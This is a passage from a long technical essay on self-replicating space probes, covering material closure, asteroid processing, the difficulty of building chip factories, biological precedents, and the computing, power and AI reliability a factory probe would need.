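Borgue and Hein accept that their probe could not make every part of a copy. It would weigh 70 kg, carry 18 square metres of solar cells and work among the asteroids. It would collect metal powder from one type of asteroid and carbon-rich material from another, and mix them into a "metal clay". A 5 kg printer would shape the clay into parts, and heating would burn off the binder and fuse the metal. A robotic arm would both scoop up the raw material and assemble the parts.

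The probe would use local material to build 47 kg of each 70 kg copy, mostly the structure and the mechanical parts of the printer and mining gear. The other 23 kg, including computers, solar cells and wiring, would have to come from Earth. Borgue and Hein round the locally built share, called closure, to 70%. They calculate that, counting only launch costs, the design becomes cheaper than sending ordinary 25 kg probes after about 17 copies.

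That figure is sensitive to small changes in the mass each copy needs from Earth. At exactly 70% closure, each copy needs 21 kg, which is 4 kg less than an ordinary probe, so it takes 17 or 18 copies to make up for the 70 kg of the original. With the 23 kg in the paper's own mass breakdown, each copy saves only 2 kg, and breaking even takes 35 copies. The calculation also leaves out development costs, which would probably be higher for the replicating probe.

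Some of the steps have been carried out separately. The company Planetary Resources has printed an object from powdered meteorite metal, and the Japanese probe Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx have collected material from asteroids. Borgue and Hein expected in 2020 that a partly replicating probe could fly within ten years, but nobody has yet combined these steps on one spacecraft. Their probe runs on sunlight, so it could not leave the solar system.

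Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, instead looks for parts simple enough to make almost anywhere. Ellery reasons that any robot is an arrangement of electric motors under electronic control, so a machine that can print motors and electronics can make all the other machines. The 2022 paper lists about two dozen materials, including iron, aluminium, nickel, tungsten, glass and silicone. Ellery proposes vacuum tubes in place of chips because they can be made from fewer materials and under less exacting conditions. Tubes are bulky, so Ellery would wire them as analogue neural networks to keep the computer smaller.

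Ellery's group has built a 3D-printed electric motor, but its coils were wound separately and people did much of the assembly by hand. In another test, the group used a lens to melt aluminium alloy directly onto silicone, a step towards printing metal and insulation in a single part. The group also used a printed motor and gears to demonstrate simple self-assembly with two hinged panels. As of 2022, Ellery had not printed the parts of a vacuum tube.

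The 2025 paper cites later work on extracting silica, alumina and aluminium metal from imitation lunar soil. Calling such probes "imminent" seems premature, because nobody has combined these experiments into a process that turns rock into a working motor, and the factory would also have to make its own furnace linings and insulation.

### A factory ship with a finite stock

A factory ship would carry a fixed stock of vitamins to another star and build ordinary probes there, but never another factory ship. Its machinery has to last, but it does not need high closure as the probes do, so its designers can equip it with the best tools available at home, however hard these are to make.

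Suppose the ship carries 200 tonnes of vitamins and builds one-tonne probes with 90% closure. Each probe uses 100 kg of the stock, so the ship can build 2,000 of them. The same stock would allow only ten copies of the 500-tonne seed.

The need for vitamins, the parts a probe can't make from local material, limits how far the probes can spread. Ellery puts the local density of stars at about 0.004 per cubic light-year, so 2,000 probes, one to a star, could cover a sphere about 50 light-years in radius. Doubling that radius would take eight times as many probes. At the same density, covering every star within 1,000 light-years would take about 17 million probes and 1.7 million tonnes of vitamins.

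Ageing may limit the reach even more. At 0.01c, a probe that works for 1,000 years can travel only 10 light-years from the factory, and about 17 stars lie within that range. A line of replicating probes avoids this problem by building new hardware at every stop. However, a probe that does not replicate does not have to brake. If the factory ship could build a large laser, it could send out fast, lightweight sails that fly past their targets, but most of the laser's components would probably have to come from home.

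Giving up replication may be only a small disadvantage for a survey of nearby stars. In a companion paper, *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980), Valdes and Freitas found replicating probes superior to one-shot probes for searches of more than 1,000 stars, out to more than 100 light-years. Freitas estimated that his replicating ship would cost about $100 trillion, a hundred times as much as Daedalus, so it would have to return data from at least a hundred times as many systems to be worth the money. Exploring further with factory ships would mean continuing to pay for new ones, the expense that replication was meant to avoid.

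## The parts that are hardest to make

Marinko, who has spent a career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, thinks the last few per cent of closure consists of the parts that are hardest to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. In Marinko's view, writers on self-replicating probes look for the difficulty in propulsion, navigation or AI, and cover manufacturing in a single sentence. No law of physics forbids any manufacturing step. But each step depends on others that industry on Earth handles in the background, and Marinko knows of no study that follows the whole chain and accounts for every material going in and out. The two articles drew nearly 50 comments, some from engineers, and these considerably weakened parts of the case.

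### Ore, furnaces and insulation

Ore is harder to concentrate than to dig up. Plants on Earth often concentrate it by letting heavy grains sink in water or by floating the useful ones off, but an asteroid has hardly any gravity, no air and no liquid water. Magnets and electric fields can sort dry grains, but Marinko objects that nobody has used them at industrial scale in microgravity, and that both work poorly on fine, clinging, electrically charged dust.

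Gravity is the simplest of these to replace. Several readers suggested spinning the plant. A drum 10 metres in radius that turns 9.5 times a minute gives material at its rim the same weight it has on Earth. A sealed drum can also reuse its water, which many asteroids and comets contain. Magnetic sorting has worked in a laboratory, where Earth's gravity and air made conditions easier. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports turning imitation lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printers, starting with magnets to concentrate the feldspar.

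Some asteroids also consist largely of metallic nickel and iron, which Marinko accepts as a ready supply. So for common metals, the lack of gravity, water and air seems to require extra equipment but cause few other problems. Scarce elements remain a problem, as molybdenum was for Freitas's ship.

The second difficulty is lining the furnaces. The linings are made of refractories, ceramics that withstand great heat, and a factory needs a lined furnace to fire them. The seed can land with a lined furnace, but it must then make new linings from local minerals fast enough to replace worn ones and supply its copies.

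Readers proposed doing without a lining by using an alternating current in a coil to melt a lump of metal and levitate it magnetically. Marinko concedes that this works for melting and casting nickel-iron, but points out that a lining also keeps heat in. Without one, the molten metal radiates heat from its whole surface, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature.

A one-kilogram ball of iron at its melting point radiates about 3 kilowatts, so in seven minutes it loses as much energy as it took to melt. A one-tonne ball has less surface for its mass and takes over an hour. The heat loss is therefore modest if the factory melts large batches quickly. One reader suggested putting a mirrored shell around the melt, which would reduce the loss further. Marinko later agreed that energy is probably not the scarce resource.

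The stronger objection is that most metal in rock is bound to oxygen, and removing the oxygen takes a hot, corrosive, enclosed vessel that needs a lining. Powder metallurgy avoids melting. The Swedish company Höganäs removes the oxygen from iron oxide while it is still solid, and the resulting powder can be pressed into shape and heated until it fuses. But Marinko notes that this process needs long tunnel furnaces full of hydrogen or carbon monoxide, and these furnaces also have linings.

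So the factory has to make refractories. Abelard Lindsey, a reader who works in the chip industry, recalled that a friend who researched metallurgy for space thought the problem would take a decade or two to solve. Marinko called that a fair estimate and now treats linings as a research task.

Insulation seems to be the weakest of Marinko's examples. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic, made from oil and gas. Glass, mica and ceramics also insulate, but they are brittle and hard to apply to fine wire. Readers replied that carbon-rich meteorites are 3 to 5% organic matter, and Marinko answered that the factory would still have to extract it from the rock.

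At 4%, a tonne of organic matter requires at least 25 tonnes of rock, far less than the roughly 70,000 tonnes that Freitas's factory digs up for each tonne of ship. Heating the rock in a closed vessel would drive off much of the carbon as gas, without the need to sort grains. The factory could then use the gas to make plastics, or the silicones that Ellery prefers because they last longer and tolerate radiation. If that failed, it could embed metal tracks in fused ceramic powder, as another reader suggested.

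### What a chip factory needs

The critics and the optimists largely agree about semiconductors. Lindsey called them by far the biggest hurdle, and Marinko admits to having no better solution.

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the exposed pattern, add material or implant atoms. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. According to Silicon Canals, older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the most advanced use 13.5 nanometres. *Semiconductor Fabs I* says that the earliest integrated circuits took dozens of steps to make, while a leading modern chip may take thousands, in a plant with hundreds or thousands of machines. The process can take more than three months, according to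 ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*.

Long processes are very sensitive to small errors. If each of N steps succeeds with probability p, the share of chips that work is

yield = p^N

If each step in making a chip succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step process leaves 61% of the chips working, but a 1,000-step process leaves only one in 23,000. For 90% of chips to survive 1,000 steps, each step must succeed 99.99% of the time.

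Counts of the inputs to chipmaking differ. An industry report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Industry Study Details Semiconductor Industry Globalization Problem* gives as many as 300 for fabrication, and the OECD says some chips need up to 500 specialty chemicals. Marinko writes of tens of thousands of specialised inputs, presumably including those needed to make the machines. This larger count is the relevant one for a probe, which would have to build the machines too.

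Some of the chemicals must be pure to parts per trillion, according to McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America*. One part per trillion is a gram of impurity in a million tonnes. Even the United States depends on other countries for some of these supplies. In a survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), companies were significantly concerned about domestic sources of bare wafers, wet chemicals and gases such as helium, neon and nitrogen trifluoride.

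### Why a small output still needs a large factory

A very large fab finishes about 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiAnalysis. A probe might need only a few wafers' worth of chips in a century, but its fab would not be millions of times smaller. It would still need at least one of each kind of machine, and each machine weighs the same whether it handles one wafer or a million. One of the most advanced lithography machines weighs over 150 tons (Huge Magazine, 2026), about a third as much as Freitas's entire seed. Engineers also tune a process by comparing results across many wafers, so a fab that makes very few would give them less data to work with.

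The best attempt to shrink a chip factory, or fab, is Japan's Minimal Fab. Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) describe machines about 30 cm wide and 1.4 metres tall that process wafers half an inch across. The machines need no clean room because they keep dust out of only the space immediately around the wafer. A standard 12-inch wafer has nearly 600 times the area of these wafers, but SemiMedia reports that a 12-inch fab has only 100 times the area of a Minimal Fab production line, which still takes up about two tennis courts.

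Minimal Fab shows that chip-making can be compact and automatic. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reports in *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) that one of its circuit engineers used the system to make a working chip of about 1,000 transistors without special manufacturing skills. JAXA wants such chips for its spacecraft, which need many different kinds in small batches. But the system still relies on the ordinary chip industry for its silicon, rather than starting from rock. According to Nanoindustry, a laser cuts its small wafers out of standard ones.

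Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that Fab2, an American company, builds all its own tools, from pumps and valves to lithography machines, and plans to mass-produce complete fabs. This is probably the closest anyone has come to closure in chip-making equipment, although people run the factory and nothing in the article suggests that Fab2 makes its own raw materials.

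Fab2 draws patterns with an electron beam, which is far slower than projecting them. That is a serious drawback for a business, but it matters much less for a probe that can spend decades making a few thousand chips. The beam also needs a vacuum, which space already provides. A replicating probe would do better to copy this kind of fab than the kind that makes the most advanced chips.

The fab also doesn't have to fit into the seed, because the factory can build it later. A thousand machines averaging ten tonnes each would make up only 3% of the mass of Freitas's full-grown factory. One reader proposed that the factory grow this way, using crude tools to make better ones, as people did. Marinko replied that people had a whole planet of concentrated ores, water and air, and that nobody has counted the stages or worked out what each would require. Building the fab later solves the launch-mass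 problem, but the factory must still become able to make everything in the fab, and its robots need another source of chips until then.

### Simpler computers

A probe could use worse chips. A computer's number of switches times its clock rate is a crude measure of its raw computing power, though real performance also depends on memory and design.

| Technology | Switches | Clock rate | Switches × clock rate | What exists |
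|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern chip | 1 billion or more | 1 GHz or more | 10¹⁸ or more | mass production on Earth |
| Coarse silicon chip | 5 million | 200 MHz | 10¹⁵ | mass production in the 1990s; about 1,000 transistors from JAXA's automated small fab |
| Flexible thin-film chip | 30,000 | up to 10 MHz | 3 × 10¹¹ | working processors |
| Room of vacuum tubes | 17,500 | 0.1 MHz | 2 × 10⁹ | computers of the 1940s |

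Using chips with coarser features sacrifices surprisingly little. Sam Zeloof, one of Fab2's founders, made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, with features down to roughly 300 nanometres. Commercial chips of the mid-1990s had features about that size, several million transistors and clock rates near 200 MHz. By the measure in the table, a thousand of these commercial chips match one modern chip. Together they would use perhaps 20 to 30 kilowatts, which a factory with megawatts of power could spare. But the manufacturing process is still long, and being able to make small features is not enough to produce a chip with millions of working transistors.

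Flexible electronics avoid the hottest steps in chipmaking. Manufacturers deposit a thin film of semiconductor, typically indium-gallium-zinc oxide, on plastic. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) puts the limit at tens of thousands of transistors and kilobytes of memory. The working processors listed in *Computing with Printed and Flexible Electronics* (2025) run at 40 to 10 million cycles a second. Engineers have also made a flexible version of the 6502, a 1970s processor. *Multi-project wafers for flexible thin-film electronics by independent foundries* reports that 42% of the 104 chips tested from one process worked.

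That is enough to control a motor or a valve. But the better flexible chips still come from a fab that deposits, patterns and etches films, and indium is rare. Substitutes can be hard to find. Lindsey described a colleague who spent years trying to replace an indium compound in display screens and failed. Borgue and Hein say that existing machines for printing electronics weigh over 100 kg, more than their entire 70 kg probe.

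In *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Ellery concludes that making solid-state chips from lunar material is impossible, partly because the Moon lacks the usual reagents. A carbon-rich asteroid would be less restrictive. Ellery would instead use vacuum tubes, which need very little scarce material. *ISRU Neural Computing* puts the Moon's tungsten content at only 370 parts per billion, but if each tube used 10 milligrams, 17,500 tubes would need only the tungsten in about 470 tonnes of soil.

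Size is the main difficulty. ENIAC, the 1940s computer in the last row of the table, weighed over 25 tonnes and used 150 kilowatts. At the same mass and power per tube, a machine with a billion tubes would weigh 1.4 million tonnes, four times as much as Freitas's factory, and use about 9 gigawatts.

Ellery agrees that such a computer is out of the question, and so proposes wiring the tubes as analogue neural networks, in which voltages represent numbers. Such networks suit simple control tasks and can learn to compensate for inaccurate parts. However, two of the mathematical results cited in their favour support them less than they seem to. According to one, a neural network can do the work of a circuit of z logic gates in fewer layers, but may need around z^(1+ε) neurons, where ε is a small positive number. The network is therefore faster, but not necessarily smaller.

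In theory, nine artificial neurons are enough to carry out any computation. But constructions of this kind store the whole memory in the digits of a few numbers, which requires unlimited precision, and a real voltage is reliable to only a few digits. Ellery's first test was a simulated circuit with two input neurons, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. Vacuum tubes might be able to control a digger, but they seem hopeless for the intelligence needed to manage a whole factory.

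### Carrying the chips from home

Bringing chips from home is attractive because they are so light. A bare chip one centimetre square weighs about 0.2 grams, so a kilogram contains some 5,000. If each copy of a probe needed a kilogram of chips, one tonne would supply a thousand copies. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) takes this approach, with one spacecraft bringing the vitamins (parts that are too hard to make on site) for 3,000 small robots and most other equipment coming from the asteroid. The plan also uses mechanical controls in places, because they are much simpler to make than electronics.

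*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) likewise finds nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, because making chips would require heavy equipment and take up much of a young industry's resources. It also finds that the mass of imported electronics becomes very large as the industry grows. If probes needed one kilogram of imported electronics for each of ten billion stars, the first probes would have to carry ten million tonnes. Aging is another limit, since with Freitas's thousand-year generations, the tenth generation would run on chips about 10,000 years old.

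A mixed design would make the stock of imported chips last longer. The factory could produce coarse chips for its many motors and sensors, and save the imported ones for the few computers that need them. This might be enough for a lineage meant to last tens of generations, but the stock would still run out eventually.

### Life as a precedent

Living cells have the closure that Marinko doubts machines can reach. A cyanobacterium, a microbe that lives by photosynthesis, builds every part of itself from light, gases, water and dissolved minerals. Marinko calls this the deepest challenge to the argument and answers that self-replication is easy if errors and long delays are acceptable. A cell needs no vacuum, pure silicon or accurate bearings. The water around it carries in the materials it needs, and natural selection removes the failures. A probe, however, has to build a particular machine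 to specified tolerances within decades.

The point about water and materials is persuasive, but the point about time confuses designing a cell with copying one. Evolution took billions of years to find the design, whereas some bacteria copy it in 20 minutes, with less than one error per billion letters of DNA. Enzymes also position atoms more precisely than any machine tool. Engineers who borrowed this machinery would not have to wait for it to evolve. A probe also doesn't have to copy itself within decades, and Freitas assumed a generation of a thousand years.

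Cells show that self-replication is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a factory can copy rocket engines and computers. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) finds that most designs for self-replicating probes are significantly more complex than the living habitats it proposes. It attributes much of the difference to the probes' semiconductors and the aim of copying everything.

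Some readers therefore suggested a hybrid that would use organisms for chemistry and imported electronics for computing. Parts of this have worked. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial cell controlled by a genome they had synthesised chemically. In 2019, the BioRock experiment on the International Space Station showed that a bacterium could leach rare-earth elements from basalt in microgravity. People supplied the nutrients in both experiments, and making a metal part from the extracted elements would take a separate process.

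In 2021, a team in the United States reported that small clusters of frog cells could sweep loose cells together into new clusters that did the same. The team had provided the loose cells, so the clusters were replicating from ready-made parts, much like von Neumann's machine in its container.

Molecular assemblers, an idea Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, would be tiny machines that place molecules one by one to build almost anything, including more assemblers. Researchers can already move single atoms, and one reader cited 2019 work at MIT in which they did so in graphene with an electron beam. But a gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms, and a device that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build that gram. Assemblers would therefore be useful only in enormous numbers, so they would first have to copy themselves. Ribosomes show that molecular assembly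 can work, but they make only proteins. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that replicates.

### What people have made in space

Shaping parts in orbit is now fairly well established. Borgue and Hein note that a plastic printer has operated on the International Space Station since 2016. A European Space Agency machine printed the first metal part there in 2024. Both used material from Earth. Engineers have also developed a printer that uses a flow of gas to hold down metal powder, which would otherwise float about.

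People have made much less from local material. On Mars, NASA's MOXIE experiment extracted 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. Work with rock has stayed in laboratories on Earth. An early example is the object that Planetary Resources printed from meteorite metal. Ellery's aluminium wire is a more complete demonstration because it was made from imitation soil and a printer can use it. According to Electronic Specifier's *Moon dust electronics*, the Danish Technological Institute is working on circuits made with lunar soil, partly so that crews on the Moon could repair equipment. As of December 2026, nobody had made a working electronic component on another world from material found there.

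## The intelligence the probe must carry

A probe at Proxima Centauri would wait 8.5 years for a reply from Earth, and one at a star 100 light-years away would wait 200. With delays that long, nobody on Earth could free a jammed drill or shut down an overheating furnace. A Mars rover stops or backs away by itself when it meets an unexpected obstacle, but it then waits for instructions. A factory at Proxima Centauri that did the same would be idle for 8.5 years after each unexpected problem and would rarely run.

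Earth could still help with slower decisions. Freitas's probe spends a thousand years at each star, long enough for a factory at Proxima to send Earth over a hundred questions, waiting for each answer before sending the next. A factory 100 light-years away could send only five. Both figures assume that someone on Earth keeps listening for centuries.

### What the machine has to decide

The probe first has to choose where to land. From orbit it can only estimate what lies below the surface, and a heavy seed factory may not have the fuel to take off again if the ore is poor.

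The AI then has to adapt its designs to the materials it finds. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, consider this the main challenge for a replicating probe's AI. Sintering, which heats powder until the grains fuse, works with many kinds of loose rock, but the parts may be weaker than those made from pure metals. Stronger alloys need processes specific to each metal. If a moon had too little molybdenum for Freitas's ship, the AI would have to choose another heat-resistant metal, work out how to refine it, redesign every part that used molybdenum, and test the results.

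The AI needs judgement to diagnose faults. When a refinery's output falls, the cause might be poorer ore, a worn furnace lining or a faulty sensor, and each needs a different fix. The AI also has to plan decades ahead. Freitas's main factory, for example, has to keep replacing its floating fuel plants for centuries while it repairs its own equipment and builds a starship.

### Four classes of AI probe

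Hein and Baxter sort AI probes by what they have to do.

- An Explorer carries out a science programme that people have planned in advance, and makes spare parts from existing designs.
- A Philosopher forms and tests its own hypotheses, and makes limited use of local material, for example to build smaller probes or copies of itself.
- A Founder builds on a large scale, up to habitats for people or changes to a whole planet.
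- An Ambassador makes contact with extraterrestrials, like the probe Bracewell imagined, and so must translate and converse.

Hein and Baxter class self-replicating probes as Philosophers, but they list finding resources, designing, processing materials, building and testing as abilities of Founders alone. A replicating probe needs all of these, so it seems to belong with the Founders. Hein and Baxter expect Founders to need general abilities, not just a set of specialised programs.

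To compare the classes, they borrow a measure of general intelligence from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

score = sum of (weight of environment × weight of goal × expected success)

The sum runs over every environment the probe might meet and every goal it might have there. Hein and Baxter argue that an Explorer trained only on data from the solar system would score close to zero in surroundings that did not resemble that data. A Philosopher might avoid this with a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will improve its results. Nobody has built a practical one, and a program that can rewrite its own goals could drift from the original ones. Current AI models can answer many questions unlike any in their training data, so the distinction between Explorers and Philosophers is less sharp than it looked in 2018.

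### Knowledge, hardware and power

Storing what an AI knows, running it and powering it place very different demands on a probe.

The storage for an AI model's knowledge can weigh very little. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills one terabyte at one byte per parameter. A one-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram. These cards lose data as their charge leaks away, so a long crossing would need a more durable medium, but even one a thousand times heavier would weigh only about 250 grams per terabyte.

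The computer is much heavier. Hein and Baxter assumed that a human-level AI would need as much computing as a simulation of the human brain, which they put at 10²⁰ operations per second. They estimated that contemporary or near-future computers would need between 1 megawatt and 100 gigawatts for this, whereas a brain runs on about 25 watts. For a probe built between 2050 and 2060, they forecast 40 tonnes of computers, 100 tonnes of solar cells, 100 tonnes of radiators and 20 tonnes of other equipment. The total of 260 tonnes would fit within Daedalus's 450-tonne payload.

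Hardware has moved quickly towards that forecast. Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, weighs about 142 kg, draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and performs roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is 2.5 × 10¹⁴ per kilogram, a tenth of what Hein and Baxter forecast for 2050. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 2,800 of these servers, which would weigh 400 tonnes and draw 40 megawatts. Solar cells and radiators, each at Hein and Baxter's one kilowatt per kilogram, would bring the probe to around 480 tonnes before any other equipment. The comparison somewhat favours the server, because its figure is for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. At the precision of a scientific supercomputer, it is about a hundred times slower.

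But a useful AI may need far fewer than 10²⁰ operations per second. The same server has 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model and answer many requests at once. The table shows what running that server would require on two kinds of craft.

| | One server needs | Gram-scale craft | One-tonne craft near a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 1 terabyte, under a gram | possible | easy |
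| Computing hardware | 142 kg | a few grams for the whole craft | about a seventh of the mass |
| Electrical power | 14.3 kW | under 1 milliwatt in flight | about 35 m² of solar cells |

Even with a full milliwatt of power, a gram-scale craft would have to save energy for five and a half months to run the server for one second, and for about 1,600 years to run it for an hour. Near a star, a sail covered in solar cells could collect more power, but the server would still weigh tens of thousands of times as much as the craft. A milliwatt is enough for a very small neural network, perhaps one that picks out the best pictures, but not for an AI that could run a factory.

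A one-tonne craft could carry a server with its power and cooling systems and still have mass to spare. At Hein and Baxter's one kilowatt per kilogram, the server would need only about 14 kg of solar cells and 14 kg of radiators. Even if both were ten times heavier, which is closer to present spacecraft, the whole system would come to about 430 kg. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *von Neumann AI Probe* project lists heat removal among the main constraints, along with the computer's power demand and the power supply. In a vacuum, heat can leave the craft only as radiation. A 60°C panel kept out of starlight and radiating from both faces would need an area of about 11 square metres to cool one server.

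Proxima is so dim that the probe would have to orbit about 25 times closer to it than the Earth is to the Sun to get the same power from each solar cell as it would near Earth. The cells would also have to suit Proxima's redder light.

Companies are now planning computers of this size for space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes AI1, a satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026. It has solar panels some 70 metres across and about 120 kilowatts of computing, enough power for eight of the servers above. AI1 is meant for low Earth orbit, where SpaceX can replace it when it fails.

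Replacing servers is a bigger problem for a factory than the mass of the first one. If a server lasts ten years in use, keeping one running for 500 years takes 50 servers, or about 7 tonnes. A factory that needed a hundred running at a time would use up 710 tonnes, well over the 443 tonnes of Freitas's entire seed. Running the chips slower and cooler would help, but a slow replicator that needs a lot of computing would probably have to make its own chips.

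Hein and Baxter would switch the AI off during the crossing for lack of power, which might also protect it from some kinds of radiation damage. But their Explorer probe has to correct its course and deal with faults on the way, so a probe would need a small, low-power controller for the flight that can switch on the main computer once starlight can power it.

### AI in late 2026

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

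Taken at face value, this trend implies that AI could run a factory in less than three years. Ten years of one person's work is about 20,000 hours, or 740 times the present horizon, and the horizon would reach that length after nine and a half doublings at the current rate.

The trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are less certain, because people differ in how long they take to complete a task. If METR's testers as a group were as unusual as one person typically is, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

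Each tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark estimates of AI time horizons with data on research tasks inside two AI companies. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A constant gap of that size would delay the extrapolated dates by only about a year and a half, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

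Judgement is also harder to train than coding, because nobody can check the answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, although the newest models came close to the required standard. Much of a factory's work is easy to check, such as whether a pump works. Choosing a mine is more like designing a test, because a bad choice may not become apparent for decades.

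### Consistency and eyesight

A factory also has to get easy things right nearly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four similar variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but when a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%.

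Individual human testers made mistakes too, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. They scored lower than the best models, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that some model had failed.

The pattern of the errors matters more for a probe. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. Asking the same model again will therefore often produce the same wrong answer, and copies of one model checking each other's work in a factory would miss the same errors.

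Many of those blind spots are visual. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped the models far less than it did with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses. A factory could inspect its parts with specialised cameras and measuring instruments, but it would still need general eyesight to notice problems nobody had anticipated.

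The required reliability depends on how many chances there are to fail. If a factory does N jobs and each has a probability q of causing damage that it cannot repair, its chance of surviving them all is

(1 − q)^N ≈ exp(−qN)

With one major job a day for 500 years, N is about 183,000. For a 90% chance of survival, q can be at most about one in 1.7 million. The AI can make mistakes more often than that, because most do no lasting harm if the factory tests its work, keeps spares and never risks all its equipment at once. A fallible AI could therefore run a well-designed factory, but only if the factory's checks were largely independent of one another.

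### Robots at work

Robots do some physical jobs reliably and at large scale. *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the worldwide fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week. These robots work in warehouses, where the boxes are similar and people can step in.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Xiaomi's robots sorted car parts for a full eight-hour shift, and their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% by July (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). If a robot handled one part a minute, it would still fail about ten times a shift at the 98% rate. The warehouse company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid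 robots*).

Robots perform worse in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes they had never seen. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%, so better training data made a large difference. But an asteroid differs more from a home than one home does from another, and nobody has a large set of recordings of robots working on asteroids.

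The longest unattended production runs last for weeks. In Japan, FANUC's robots have assembled other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, though people still supply the parts and repair the machines. A period of 500 years is about 6,000 times longer than that. Such factories show that machines can do many of the separate jobs involved in production, but nobody has left one alone long enough to learn how it would cope with slow problems, such as a gearbox that wears out after eight years or dust that builds up in a seal. Running a thousand factories for a year would reveal many random faults, but not the ones that take ten years to develop.

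### Faster design on Earth

AI could help long before a probe needs it on board. An AI system has already proposed the trajectory for Fermi Explorer, and others could compare thousands of engine layouts, write control software, or search for a set of machines that can make all of one another's parts. The iterative search for closure that the 1980 NASA study proposed seems especially suited to AI because it requires tracking an enormous list of parts and processes.

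However, a good design depends on good measurements. A simulation can predict how a bearing will wear in asteroid dust only if somebody has measured how that dust behaves, and nobody has done this for most of the places a probe might land. Heating a part speeds up some kinds of ageing, so engineers can reproduce centuries of diffusion in months, but this works only for ageing mechanisms they know about.

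Suppose a probe takes 10 years to design and 20 to build and test. If AI made design a hundred times faster, the total would fall from 30 years to just over 20. AI could also shorten building and testing by choosing more informative experiments and running many at once, though a ten-year endurance test would still take ten years.

Hein and Baxter call testing before launch mandatory and suggest doing it through asteroid mining, construction in space, and bases on the Moon or Mars. Tests in the outer solar system would be more realistic because signals take hours to get there. For a stricter test, engineers could build a factory on a nearby asteroid and delay every reply to it by 8.5 years.

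### Sending data home

A probe that has to act alone can still report what it finds. The difficulty is that its beam spreads out on the way. A transmitter of area Aₜ and power Pₜ, sending at wavelength λ over a distance r to a receiver of area Aᵣ, delivers a power of roughly

Pᵣ = PₜAₜAᵣ / (λ²r²)

Bailer-Jones compares radio and laser signals from a 10-watt transmitter one metre wide at Proxima. At a radio wavelength of 3.6 cm, a 70-metre dish on Earth would receive one photon about every six minutes. At a laser wavelength of one micrometre, a 10-metre telescope would receive two photons a second. With a 4-metre transmitter and a hundred such telescopes, the rate rises to 3,100 a second.

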